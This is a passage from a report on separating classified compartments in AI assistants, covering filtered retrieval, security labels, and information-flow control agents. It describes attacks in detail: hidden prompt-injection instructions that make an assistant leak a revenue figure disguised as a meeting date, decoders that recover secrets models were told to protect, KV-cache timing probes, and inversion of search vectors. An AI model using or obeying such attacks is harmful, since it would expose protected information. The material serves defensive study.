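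similarity = (**q** · **d**) / (|**q**| |**d**|).

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. If a question has the vector (0.6, 0.8), a passage with the vector (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 and a passage with the vector (1, 0) scores 0.6, so the search ranks the first passage higher.

Suppose the library holds the same 1,500 documents as before: 1,000 Secret documents with no compartment, 200 reports in compartment A and 300 in compartment B. An analyst at Desk A asks when the convoy leaves Port Linden.

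1. The login system verifies the analyst's identity and supplies the label (Top Secret, {A}). Nothing the analyst types can change it.
2. The database excludes every passage whose label the analyst's label does not dominate. This leaves the passages from 1,200 documents.
3. The search converts the question into a vector and finds, say, the five most similar passages among those that remain.
4. The server places the five passages in the model's context, along with the question and the model's instructions.
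5. The model writes an answer and cites the reports it used.
6. When the session ends, the server deletes the question, the passages and the answer. German reports that secure systems often do this so that classified information is neither remembered nor used for training.

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, express the rule as a set. For a user *u* and a question *q*, the search may return only

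{*d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit},

where *D* is the collection, θ is the lowest acceptable relevance and *P* is the access policy. Ordinary search engines apply only the first condition. The second restores the kind of check that a reference monitor makes, because each passage is still a separate object with its own label.

The rule covers only what enters the context, not what the model has learned in training.

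### Filtering before or after the search

Many systems reverse steps 2 and 3, searching the whole collection first and then discarding the passages that the user may not see. This filter is easy to add to an existing search engine, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates the design the weakest of three. The database has already released the forbidden passages by the time the filter runs, so only the filter keeps them from reaching the model.

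Filtering after the search can also leave too few results. Suppose the supply clerk asks about fuel for Port Linden, and the 25 most similar passages all come from compartment A. The filter removes all 25, and the clerk gets nothing, even though the lower-ranked Secret fuel tables contain the answer.

According to *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), a system that needs *k* passages and fetches α times as many to allow for removals runs short exactly when the forbidden share of the fetched passages exceeds 1 − 1/α. With *k* = 5 and α = 5, it fetches 25 passages and runs short if more than 20 of them (80%) are forbidden. The forbidden share for the worst questions matters more than the average across all questions, and secrets about one operation tend to cluster around the same questions.

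Arceo and Narsing fetched five times as many passages as they needed, removed the forbidden ones, and measured what share of the five best permitted passages reached the user. The share was 100% with 100 passages in the collection, 10% with 1,000, and 0.2% with 50,000. No forbidden passage got through, but the system was useless with the largest collection.

Getting fewer results than usual can itself reveal information. If Desk B usually gets five passages but gets only one when it asks about Port Linden, its analysts may guess that another compartment has reports on the port. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) notes that the order of results can also carry protected information if a system ranks documents by their sensitive content before it checks permission. It therefore decides access from labels alone, before the system fetches any text.

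Even a filter that runs first may not achieve non-interference if all the units share one search index. For example, keyword search often gives rare words more weight, and compartment B's reports can change how rare a word is in the whole collection, which could change the order of Desk A's results. The effect would usually be tiny, but separate indexes avoid it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* considers separate collections the strongest design, and the Iraq analyst's library appears to work this way. The three units would need one collection for the Secret documents and one for each compartment. Desk A's question would go to two of these collections, and the server would merge the results. With many compartments, the number of collections grows quickly, and merging becomes harder.

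Filtering the search results afterwards is still useful as a second check. When an administrator withdraws someone's access, the search index may take a moment to update, but a later check can use the current permissions directly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses both filters in its main example and keeps the most restricted material in a separate collection.

### How much leakage the filters prevent

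*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 studies of ways to protect RAG systems. It reports that searching first and filtering later exposes unauthorised context in 86.1% of queries, and that rules inside the database reduce leakage between tenants (customers or departments that share a system) from 0.2% to zero. Both figures need careful interpretation, although they seem to settle the question in favour of filtering first.

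The 86.1% comes from Namboothiri, who argues that a search should consider only documents the user has permission to see. According to the survey's own list of results, the figure counts queries for which the search retrieved forbidden passages, whether or not their content reached a user. A keyword test of the answers found lower leak rates, reported as 41.3% and 29.5%. All of these rates fell to zero when the system checked permissions before searching.

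The 0.2% is two leaks in 1,000 queries, which Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) ran on a simulated system with 20 tenants for *Beyond Similarity Search*. Their simulation included the kind of programming errors that make filters fail, so the rate depends on the errors they chose to simulate and is weak evidence of how often real systems leak.

Their second system applied the access condition inside the database and leaked nothing in 1,000 queries, though that doesn't rule out a small leakage rate. The better argument for this design is that the database never returns a forbidden row, but that depends on how engineers set it up. In Budigi and Sirigiri's sample code, the condition is part of the query, so a programmer could forget to include it. A rule attached to the table itself would apply to every query.

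Arceo and Narsing's main experiment is more informative. They created 300 documents, 100 each for finance, engineering and legal departments. They then made 300 attempts to retrieve another department's material, for example by having a finance user ask for engineering documents. Another 90 attempts used prompt injection, which is text written to override a system's instructions, for example by claiming a different role.

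They repeated the tests in four configurations, with or without an access filter on the search, and with either the user's own software or the server controlling the sequence of searches and calls to the model. The table shows how often the search returned at least one forbidden passage.

| Who controls the search | Access filter | Ordinary attempts | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's software | no | 98–100% | 80.0% |
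| User's software | yes | 0% | 0% |
| Server | no | 98–100% | 62.2% |
| Server | yes | 0% | 0% |

Whether documents leaked in these tests depended on the filter, but the setup in the second row is less safe than it looks because a user who alters the software on their own computer can replace the filtered search with an unfiltered one. If the server controls the search, the user chooses only the question. The filter added about 19 milliseconds to a process that took several seconds.

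Prompt injection failed because the filter never reads the prompt. That is its main advantage over the trained refusals of the previous section, which a clever enough request can get around. But the experiment was small, and each document belonged to only one department. Arceo and Narsing's guarantee also assumes accurate labels, a reliable login system and a database that applies its filters correctly.

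*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) reports a much larger test, on a system that stores information for later conversations. Without access rules, 82% of 100,000 contexts contained something the user was not allowed to see. With access rules, none of 380,000 contexts did, whether the rules applied before or after the search. Filtering after the search found as much permitted material as filtering before it, but the test never had enough forbidden items to crowd out the permitted ones.

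### Wrong and missing labels

Like separate adapters, a filter is only as reliable as the labels on the documents.

Liu and colleagues tested this with 192 documents and four small models. The filter removed every forbidden document when the labels were correct. They then deleted some labels and let the system treat unlabelled documents as open to everyone. The filter admitted 12.5% of the forbidden documents, and the models copied long passages from them in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases.

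Treating unlabelled documents as closed to everyone brought both rates back to zero, and the models' scores on ordinary questions fell only slightly. A military system should do the same. But this does not help with wrong labels, because the system cannot tell them from correct ones. Wrong labels also let through 12.5% of the forbidden documents.

Letting an AI model decide permissions is not a safe substitute for labels. The survey cites ARBITER, a filter that used AI to judge what each role could see. It was right 85% of the time and scored lower overall than a simple fixed filter. The labels have to come from a reliable process, which is a separate problem.

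Some systems also follow links between documents. A search might start from a permitted report about a ship and follow the ship's name to a second report in compartment B. Checking permission only for the first document would miss this. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a defence, Retrieval Pivot, that checks permission at every step. Liu and colleagues report that it removed the leaks in tests on three collections, but that this kind of system remains vulnerable if 5% to 10% of the labels are wrong.

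### Recovering text from search vectors

Although a vector looks like a meaningless list of numbers, an attacker can train a model to turn it back into text. Protecting the vectors less strictly than the documents could therefore expose what the documents say. In one study that Liu and colleagues cite, such a model's reconstructions scored 83 out of 100 for similarity to the original wording. Encrypting the vectors in a way that still allowed searching reduced the score to 12.

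Desk B's analysts could not do this through a chat window, since they see only answers. The risk comes from anyone who can copy the index, such as an administrator or someone who steals a backup. Each vector therefore needs the same label as its passage, and an index that covers all three units needs the label (Top Secret, {A, B}).

Deletion is another weak point because many databases only mark a vector as deleted and keep it until someone rebuilds the index. *Ghost Vectors* (2026), another study in the survey, recovered some text from these vectors. It recovered almost nothing from clinical notes, apparently because the standard attack model performed poorly on medical language. The same weakness might protect military reports, but an attacker with similar documents could train a better model.

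Removing a spilled report from a document library is much easier than removing it from a model's weights. If a compartment B report gets into Desk A's library, staff have to delete the file, its passages and its vectors, and then rebuild the index. They also need to find any saved conversations that used the report.

### When several people read the answer

Information can also leak when someone other than the person asking reads the answer. Suppose the supply unit emails Desk A to ask when extra fuel should reach Port Linden, and an analyst asks the assistant to draft a reply. The filter checks the analyst's label and permits a compartment A report that gives the convoy's departure date as 14 May. The assistant drafts a reply requesting the fuel by 13 May. The analyst was allowed to read every document in the context, but the reply gives the supply unit a strong clue about the operation.

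Bhatt and colleagues propose a rule for such cases: the system may use a document only if every participant and every recipient is allowed to read it. In terms of labels, if the people involved have labels (*L*₁, *C*₁) to (*L*ₙ, *C*ₙ), a document with label (*L*, *C*) is permitted only when

*L* ≤ min(*L*₁, …, *L*ₙ) and *C* ⊆ *C*₁ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ.

The level can be no higher than the lowest in the group, and everyone must have all of the document's compartments.

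| Who will read the answer | Highest permitted label | Documents available |
|---|---|---|
| Desk A | (Top Secret, {A}) | 1,200 |
| Desk B | (Top Secret, {B}) | 1,300 |
| Desks A and B | (Top Secret, ∅) | 1,000 |
| Desk A and the supply unit | (Secret, ∅) | 1,000 |

The assistant could use only the 1,000 Secret documents to write the reply about fuel. It would have no information about the convoy, so the analyst would have to decide what the supply unit may be told.

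The rule also protects against hidden instructions. In Bhatt and colleagues' example, Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the message, perhaps in white text on a white background, for her assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that number as the date. The assistant finds that the revenue is $7 million and drafts a reply suggesting 7 May. Alice sees nothing odd and sends it. Human review and output filters can both miss a secret in this form, but the rule would have stopped the assistant from retrieving the revenue figure, because Bob may not see it.

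This is a modern version of the Trojan horse in the supply clerk's spreadsheet, with the assistant in place of the hidden program.

Bhatt and colleagues allow one exception. The system may include a document that Bob can't read if Alice reviews the draft before it is sent and explicitly agrees. If the assistant sends messages by itself, it must leave the document out. This exception suits a company better than an army, because an analyst's consent could establish a colleague's need-to-know but couldn't replace a missing clearance or compartment access.

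Group chats raise the same problem. The Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces Authorization Must Follow the Audience* notes that an assistant in a shared channel typically checks permission when it retrieves data but not when it posts the answer to everyone. Someone from Desk B may also join a conversation that Desk A has been using, and the earlier messages may contain compartment A material. The server would then have to start a new conversation or hide the old messages from both the newcomer and the model.

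### What retrieval cannot replace

Looking up documents gives a model facts, but it is a poor substitute for the skill in reading images that the Pentagon hopes to gain from training. If an analyst asks about a camouflaged launcher, the system could find a few similar images and add them to the model's context with the notes analysts wrote about them. This might help if the launcher is a familiar type, but it is unlikely to match what a model could learn by training on the whole collection.

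Bhatt and colleagues make a similar argument about text. They cite evidence that fine-tuning teaches a model a specialised subject more effectively than retrieval does, and see retrieval as a complement to it. A fine-tuned model also needs less explanation in its context, so each answer takes less compute.

Retrieval also works poorly for questions about a whole collection. If an analyst asks how the enemy's use of a port has changed over 200 reports, a system that retrieves only the five passages most similar to the question may miss the trend. The system could retrieve more, but the model's context can hold only so much text, and a longer context takes more computation to process.

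Desk A could combine the two methods, using an adapter trained on compartment A for skills and a filtered search for current facts. Bhatt and colleagues' rule would then apply to both. When the analyst drafts a reply to the supply unit, the server would have to switch off the compartment A adapter and exclude the compartment A reports. If no fine-tuned model is open to everyone in the conversation, the system has to use a general model.

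## Can a model hold back information that is in its context?

A model cannot reliably hold back information that is in its context. It can refuse every request to state a secret and still write answers that let a reader work it out. The servers that run a shared model can also expose part of one unit's context to another unit through reused calculations, response times and stored notes.

Instructing a model to withhold information is tempting because permission filters can block information that would improve its answers. The assistant drafting Desk A's reply to the supply unit could write a more useful one if it read the compartment A report and left out the departure date.

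### Recovering a number from harmless answers

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues tested whether models can follow such an instruction. They gave eight commercial models a secret number of one, two, four or eight digits and told them never to reveal it, hint at it or encode it. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, refused all 160 direct requests for the number. The researchers then asked them for unrelated work, such as a list of 20 random two-digit numbers.

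Researchers trained a decoder, a small language model that predicts a secret from the answers a commercial model writes while protecting it. An attacker can make the training data by giving the same commercial model many invented secrets and recording its answers. The attacker can then run the decoder on answers the model wrote while protecting a secret the attacker does not know.

The researchers recovered every two-digit test secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using the best combination of task and decoder for each model. Guessing would have succeeded 1% of the time. The decoder had seen all of these secrets in training, but a real attacker could also train one on all 100 two-digit numbers. Nearly all the four-digit secrets were new to the decoder, which still recovered 82% of them from Claude Opus 4.6 when each request took account of the digits already guessed, and 44% when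 the requests were fixed. For eight-digit secrets, the best result was 41% of individual digits, compared with 10% by chance.

Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did much better. The decoders were no better than chance at recovering secrets of four or more digits from either model, although they recovered single-digit secrets from Grok almost perfectly.

### Leakage by avoidance

The proposed cause is that a model avoids the value it is protecting, and that this avoidance can be detected. Suppose a model protecting the number 42 writes 1,000 random numbers from 00 to 99. If it chose evenly, each number would appear about ten times, and the chance that a particular number never appeared would be about 1 in 23,000, so the absence of 42 would stand out. Real models favour some numbers over others, so the decoder has to learn which numbers a model usually favours before it can recognise the gap.

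Fairoze and colleagues measure the avoidance as

suppression = 1 − *P*(secret) / 10^(−*N*),

where *P*(secret) is the share of the *N*-digit numbers in the answers that match the secret. A score of 0 means the secret appears as often as chance would predict, and 1 means it never appears. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.63 with two-digit secrets, so it wrote the protected number about 0.37% of the time instead of 1%.

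Several results fit this explanation. When the context also held other numbers of the same length, the decoder recovered only the protected one. Across the eight models, those that avoided their secrets more also tended to leak more (rank correlation 0.95). However, most of that correlation comes from the gap between the leaky and resistant models, and Claude Opus 4.6 leaked more than GPT-5.4 despite avoiding its secret slightly less.

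The wording of the instruction had a surprising effect. The table shows how often the decoder got each digit of a two-digit secret right. Random guessing would get each digit right 10% of the time.

| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, formal confidentiality policy | 64% | 62% | 68% |
| Short paragraph (used to train the decoder) | 43% | 42% | 70% |
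| "The secret is …. Keep it private." | 5% | 17% | 69% |
| One line in a file of personal notes | 4% | 8% | 66% |

The decoder was trained only on answers written under the short paragraph, yet it did better against Claude and GPT when they had the long policy. A more forceful instruction apparently makes these models avoid the number more consistently, which widens the gap that the decoder detects. A casual instruction is not a dependable defence either, because Gemini avoided the number almost completely under every wording. Each score is based on only ten secret values, so differences of a few points mean little.

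Avoiding the number cannot be the only cause of the leak. In another test, the researchers gave the models a one-digit secret and 178 questions from real chatbot users, then deleted every digit from the answers. A decoder using the general content of the answers still identified the secret 61% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, and one using their length identified it 41% of the time for GPT-5.4. A filter that removed all numbers from a draft would therefore not stop the leak.

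### What the attacker needs

The attack works only if the attacker knows how many digits the secret has and can query the same model, although a decoder trained on one model works partly on some others. The instructions must also specify a particular value to protect, because a general request to be discreet gives the model no specific value to avoid. The secrets tested were random numbers, and nobody knows how well the method would work on a sentence from an intelligence report.

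Surrounding a secret with other information can also make it harder to recover. When the protected two-digit number was one line in a file of notes that contained other numbers, the recovery rate fell from 38% to 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 49% to 1% for GPT-5.4. It stayed at about 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Desk B's analysts would meet the second condition because they use the same model as Desk A. But training the four-digit decoder for Claude Opus 4.6 took 200,000 requests and about $5,000, and an analyst who sent a military server that many requests for random numbers would stand out. If the military uses an unmodified commercial model, the analyst could train the decoder on the public version instead. The researchers also demonstrated an active attack, in which hostile instructions led two models to reveal a complete Social Security number that they had refused to state.

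### Facts and words that never appear

The same researchers looked for traces of personal facts in text the model wrote. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a random selection of facts from one user's profile, asked it for routine texts, and trained a classifier to predict from those texts whether a given fact had been in the context. The classifier's advantage, meaning the share of present facts it flagged minus the share of absent facts it flagged, was 0.319. A judge that only looked for the fact in the text had an advantage of 0.058.

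In one example, the model wrote an email about an employee's performance. The classifier detected that the model's context included a note about two books on adoption, which the email never mentioned. The classifier flagged 64% of the facts that were present and 32% of those that were not, so any single result was far from certain. Even so, Desk B might get a hint from a similar classifier that Desk A's assistant had read a report on a certain subject.

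Sometimes no training is needed to detect what a model is holding back. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second model then read two stories and guessed which was written with a given word in mind, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The secret word never appeared in a story, but for five of the seven models the reader was right 64% to 79% of the time. When the word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. A reader allowed 20 guesses named Opus's exact word in 14 of 30 trials.

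Telling the models to avoid every theme connected with the word made most of them overcorrect. The reader's accuracy fell to 25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9% for GPT-5.4, so someone who always chose the story the reader rejected would have been right 75% and 91% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, set at least ten of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whatever the secret, but when the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room.

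Short jokes leaked nothing about the secret word. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words, so the joke could not reveal which of those 11 was the secret. Most models' five-paragraph essays also leaked nothing. Holtzman and West used single words as secrets and tested mostly creative writing, so an ordinary staff report may leak less than their stories did.

Restricting the model to a few possible replies is a partial defence. If an assistant must answer outsiders by selecting one of 16 standard replies, each answer can carry at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information about anything in its context. Outsiders can still learn more by asking repeatedly, and free prose has no such tight limit.

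Better models may not solve the problem. Holtzman and West found no leakage from the versions of Llama with 3 and 8 billion weights, but the reader was right 84% of the time with the 70-billion version. In the open model OLMo-3-32B-Think, Fairoze and colleagues found that later stages of training made two-digit secrets easier to recover. They argue that a real defence would make the model's answers nearly independent of the protected value, which is close to non-interference. Training could perhaps teach a model to write every value of a short number equally often, but for secrets in ordinary language, nobody can list all the wordings and themes that would have to stay the same.

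### Shared caches and response times

A secret can also leak from a context that the other unit's model never reads. Before a model writes anything, it processes the whole context and calculates a set of intermediate numbers for each token. Servers store these numbers in a key-value cache and reuse them when a later request begins with exactly the same text. Reusing them doesn't change the answer's wording, but the first token arrives sooner.

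Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured how caching affects response time on a model with 7 billion weights. The first token took 149.6 milliseconds when the server had to process a 2,119-token opening, and 32.8 milliseconds when it found the opening in the cache. A user who sends a guess at another user's text and gets an unusually quick response therefore has evidence that someone else recently sent the same text.

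Reconstructing an unknown passage this way is hard on a modern server. The widely used serving program vLLM stores text in blocks of 16 tokens by default, and an attacker must guess a whole block correctly before the response speeds up. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are about 10⁸³ possible blocks. But military requests often follow a form. Suppose every unit's fuel request has the same wording apart from the port and the date. Ten ports and 365 dates give only 3,650 versions, and a Desk B analyst who already suspects Port Linden on 14 May can test that guess with a single request. Addagada notes that larger blocks don't protect against this kind of check.

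On a busy server, one response time is weak evidence of whether a request's opening is in the cache. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) sent pairs of requests to a live server, one whose opening was cached and one whose opening was not. The cached request was faster in 79% of pairs under ordinary traffic, but in only 63% after two programs began sending extra requests. The average time difference, divided by the random variation, fell from 0.78 to 0.21. Abu Bakar does not consider heavy traffic a defence. If each pair were independent, an attacker who took the majority result of nine pairs would still be right about 80% of the time.

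Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024 and found that seven reused cached text across all their customers (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*). At least five made changes after the researchers warned them. OpenAI and Anthropic now rule out sharing caches between organisations (*Prompt caching*, published by each company), and Microsoft rules it out between Azure subscriptions (*prompt caching*).

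These rules do little for the two desks if both belong to the same organisation. Gu and colleagues describe a slight risk within a company when some staff know things that others should not, and compartments normally divide information this way. Anthropic also separates caches by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation, on its own service and on Microsoft's, but only by organisation on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. OpenAI lets a customer assign separate cache keys to different users, and recommends doing so to guard against people who test guesses. Both companies' services report how many tokens came from the cache, so if software passes this number on to users, an attacker would not need to time responses.

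### What separate caches cost

Giving each user a separate cache removes the timing signal, because one user's request can't speed up another's. However, the server then has to process and store the same instructions for each user. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* that separate caches delayed the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a model with 13 billion weights, and by 8.3% to 38.9% on one with 70 billion.

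SafeKV keeps new text private until a series of detectors classifies it as safe to share. It cut the added delay by up to 41%, but if a detector missed a sensitive passage, that passage could be exposed until a second safeguard detected the probing. A military server already has labels, so it could keep one cache for each label instead of relying on detectors. Desk A's analysts could then reuse one another's work without affecting Desk B, but this would not enforce need-to-know among Desk A's own analysts.

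Addagada suggests sharing cached text only for the opening instructions that everyone uses. The server looks up cached text by a code calculated from its words. From the point where requests begin to differ, the server would mix a secret value for each user into that code, so identical text from two users would have different codes. If 2,000 of 2,119 tokens were common instructions, the server would keep an estimated 93% of the time saved by full sharing. With 1,500 common tokens, it would keep 63%. These figures are extrapolations from the timing measurements, and Addagada tested the defence only in simulation.

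A semantic cache stores finished answers and returns one, without running the model, when a new question is similar enough in meaning to an earlier one. If the desks shared such a cache, Desk B could receive an answer written from compartment A reports. The secret codes don't prevent this because the cache matches questions by similarity, so each label needs its own collection of stored answers.

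### Notes that outlast a conversation

Many assistants also write notes for later conversations, and these can carry information between users without any attack. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an AI laboratory assistant that records one scientist's preferred methods in a shared guide. When a colleague later asks what the group is doing, the assistant may summarise the guide and reveal unpublished work. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) shows that attackers can also extract stored records with carefully written prompts, and recommends separate memories for each user and session.

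Ordinary programming errors have the same effect. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a system that extracted facts from users' messages and saved them as separate notes. If Alice wrote that she was meeting Mallory at 3pm, the system saved that fact without an owner, and it treated notes without an owner as open to everyone. The developers found the error before it affected outside users and fixed it with one line of code. The same error would be serious in a military system, because the extracted note contains the detail that the original message's label was supposed to protect.

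Another common mistake is checking the wrong boundary. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a test on 30 May 2026 in which an assistant with low privileges could read a note belonging to another group of assistants if it had the note's identification number. The server identified the assistant making the request but checked only that both groups belonged to the same customer. The developers corrected this the next day, and all 36 further attempts failed.

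The remedies resemble those for document search. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Mudgal and colleagues in which a shared pool of memories returned other users' entries. Any one of three changes stopped this: dividing the pool, filtering it by owner, or checking ownership before the model read the results. For the two desks, the owner of each note should be a label rather than a user, and every note should keep the label of the material it came from.

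### What this means for Desk A and Desk B

Suppose one assistant serves both desks, and its context contains a compartment A report and an instruction not to tell Desk B about 14 May. A Desk B analyst repeatedly asks it for lists of possible dates for a training exercise. If the assistant always leaves out 14 May, the analyst may eventually notice the gap. A stronger instruction could make the gap more obvious, and a filter that searches each list for "14 May" would miss the problem because the date never appears.

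If the server leaves the report out of the context whenever Desk B asks a question, and keeps Desk A's caches and notes separate, the report cannot influence the list through any of these routes. Instructing the model to keep quiet is no substitute for leaving the document out, but such an instruction, like a trained refusal, can still help enforce need-to-know among people cleared for everything in the context.

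Some tasks cannot be done without the secret. If Desk B's exercise must not interfere with the convoy, any correct answer depends on the convoy's date, so Desk B will learn something about that date from the answer. Someone cleared for both compartments has to decide how much Desk B may learn. That person can give Desk B a list of permitted dates, and the assistant can then plan the exercise from the list without reading the report.

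## What classification does an AI answer carry, and how can it move between networks?

By default, an AI answer should carry the combined label of everything the model read to write it. That label is sometimes too low, because individually harmless facts can become secret when an answer combines them. Sending the answer to a less classified network requires an inspection, which works well for data in fixed formats, poorly for prose, and even worse for model weights.

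### The combined label

The combined label has the highest level of any source and all the compartments of every source:

(*L*₁, *C*₁) ⊔ (*L*₂, *C*₂) = (max(*L*₁, *L*₂), *C*₁ ∪ *C*₂).

Suppose an officer cleared for both compartments asks an assistant whether Desk B's exercise will interfere with Desk A's convoy. The assistant reads a Top Secret report from each compartment and answers, "Move the exercise to 20 May." The answer's label is (Top Secret, {A, B}). The officer may read it but neither desk may, even though Desk B is running the exercise.

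An answer can also have a label that none of its sources had. For example, an answer that draws on a Secret report in compartment A and a Top Secret report with no compartment is labeled (Top Secret, {A}).

In *enclawed*, Metere (2026) builds this arithmetic into an AI assistant for a single user. Its labels have a third part, which records who else may receive the material, and its software enforces Bell and LaPadula's two rules. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an equivalent method that lists who may read each document. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read an answer based on both.

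The model's weights count as a source too. If engineers fine-tuned the model on compartment A's reports, even its answer to a weather question is initially classified (Top Secret, {A}).

### Why labels keep rising

The combined label is cautious because it counts every document in the context, whether or not the model used it. This makes the label rise over a long task. The table shows the progress of the officer's session with a model trained only on public data.

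| What enters the context | Label of the next answer |
|---|---|
| The officer's unclassified question | (Unclassified, ∅) |
| Secret fuel tables | (Secret, ∅) |
| Convoy report from compartment A | (Top Secret, {A}) |
| Exercise plan from compartment B | (Top Secret, {A, B}) |
| Public weather forecast | (Top Secret, {A, B}) |

If the officer now asks for a summary of the forecast to send to the supply unit, the summary carries the highest label in the table, so the unit is not allowed to read it. The same summary would be unclassified in a new session, but labels cannot fall during a session. ADEPT-50 classified too much for the same reason.

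A finer rule would label each sentence by the documents that influenced it, but nobody can yet identify those documents reliably. A language model calculates each new token from all the text before it, so a report can affect the wording of a sentence that never mentions it. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), engineers can currently only assume that an output carries the labels of all its inputs. The paper warns of "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels stop being useful.

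It suggests three lines of research. Labels could state how much information an output carries about each input, instead of treating influence as all or nothing. Researchers could remove or alter one input and measure how the model's behaviour changes. They could also study the model's internal calculations to trace each input's influence directly.

Removing inputs is the easiest of these to try, but it is hard to do thoroughly. Two documents may supply the same fact, so removing only one does not change the answer. Testing every combination of 20 documents would take about a million runs (2²⁰).

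A method by Siddiqui and colleagues, which Costa and colleagues describe, avoids some of the difficulty by regenerating the answer. A program estimates which messages in the context mattered, removes the others, and has the model answer from what remains. The new answer was about as useful as the original and can carry a lower label, because the removed messages were not in the model's input. However, the program used all the messages to choose which to remove, so a secret could still influence that choice.

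Engineers also have to decide how much text each label should cover. A model reads its context as one stream of tokens that doesn't show where one source ends and another begins. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests using boundaries that the software already records, such as those between messages or between passages from different websites.

### Enforcing labels on an AI agent

Labels matter more when the model is an agent, which can act on a task by calling tools, or programs that search files, send messages or book transport. Information flow control attaches labels to the data these tools return and enforces them on everything the agent does with that data.

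Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built an agent of this kind called FIDES. It labels each piece of data with who may read it and whether it comes from a trusted source. The trust label guards against prompt injection, since an outsider's email might contain hidden instructions. Ordinary software outside the model tracks the labels and controls whether each tool may run.

FIDES also keeps some data away from the planning model so that the label on the model's context does not rise. Suppose Desk A's assistant has read only Secret material when an analyst asks it to send the latest convoy report to the head of the desk.

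1. The planning model asks for a search, and the software finds a report labelled (Top Secret, {A}).
2. Because this label is higher than the context's, the software stores the report in memory and shows the model only a name for it, such as "report_1".
3. The model asks to send "report_1" to the head of the desk.
4. The software replaces the name with the text and checks whether every recipient may read it. The head of the desk may, so the message goes out.

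The model arranged the delivery without reading the report, so its context is still labelled Secret and it can write to the supply unit. If it had tried to send "report_1" to that unit, the software would have blocked the message.

When a task depends on what the hidden data contains, FIDES can send the data to a separate model that has no tools. The planning model can require the reply to take a fixed form, such as yes or no, and software then prevents the separate model from writing anything else. The label also records the form of the reply, because a yes or no carries at most one bit of information. An organisation can therefore write a rule that lets a one-bit reply go to networks where a paragraph could not. Several replies together can still reveal more, since nine yes-or-no replies are enough to identify one date in a year.

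Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and 36 malicious tasks that an attacker tries to slip in. Using GPT-4o with no rules in force, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the rules in force, none succeeded against either.

The rules also blocked legitimate work. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

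| Agent (GPT-4o) | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary, with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

FIDES only partly reversed the drop in completed tasks that the rules caused. Some failures were intended, as when a banking task required the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file. In others, GPT-4o mixed up the names of stored items or read something it did not need. A better model makes fewer of these mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

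In a follow-up from the same group, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) examine how often a person has to step in. They report that such rules reduce the number of tasks agents complete on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They argue that the comparison with agents that lack such rules is unfair, because in real use those agents usually ask a person to approve every important action. An agent with labels needs to ask only when an action would break a rule.

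The Prudentia agent takes the rules into account when it plans. With o3-mini and no human approval, it completed 59.1% of the tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that needed approval for every important action. When people could approve blocked actions, Prudentia with o4-mini completed 73.2% of the tasks with about 19 approvals in total, while FIDES completed 75.7% with about 37. Fewer requests should make people less likely to approve them without reading them.

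These experiments provide little evidence of how keeping secrets between units would affect task completion. FIDES set data aside only if it was untrusted, whether or not it was secret. Its rules for sending data were also looser than military ones. They allowed a message if all its recipients were permitted to read the contents, or if no untrusted data had influenced the decision to send it. A company can reasonably assume that an employee who sends a confidential file on purpose has a reason. The military would have to enforce the limit on recipients every time, and nobody has measured how many tasks would then fail.

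FIDES also falls short of non-interference. It controls where data goes, but someone who sees which actions the agent takes may still learn about the data it read. If Desk A's assistant reads the convoy report and then cancels a fuel delivery, the supply unit learns something even if the cancellation contains no secret text. Costa and colleagues considered blocking such clues too restrictive, because after reading secret data the agent could no longer use any tool whose effects less-cleared people can see.

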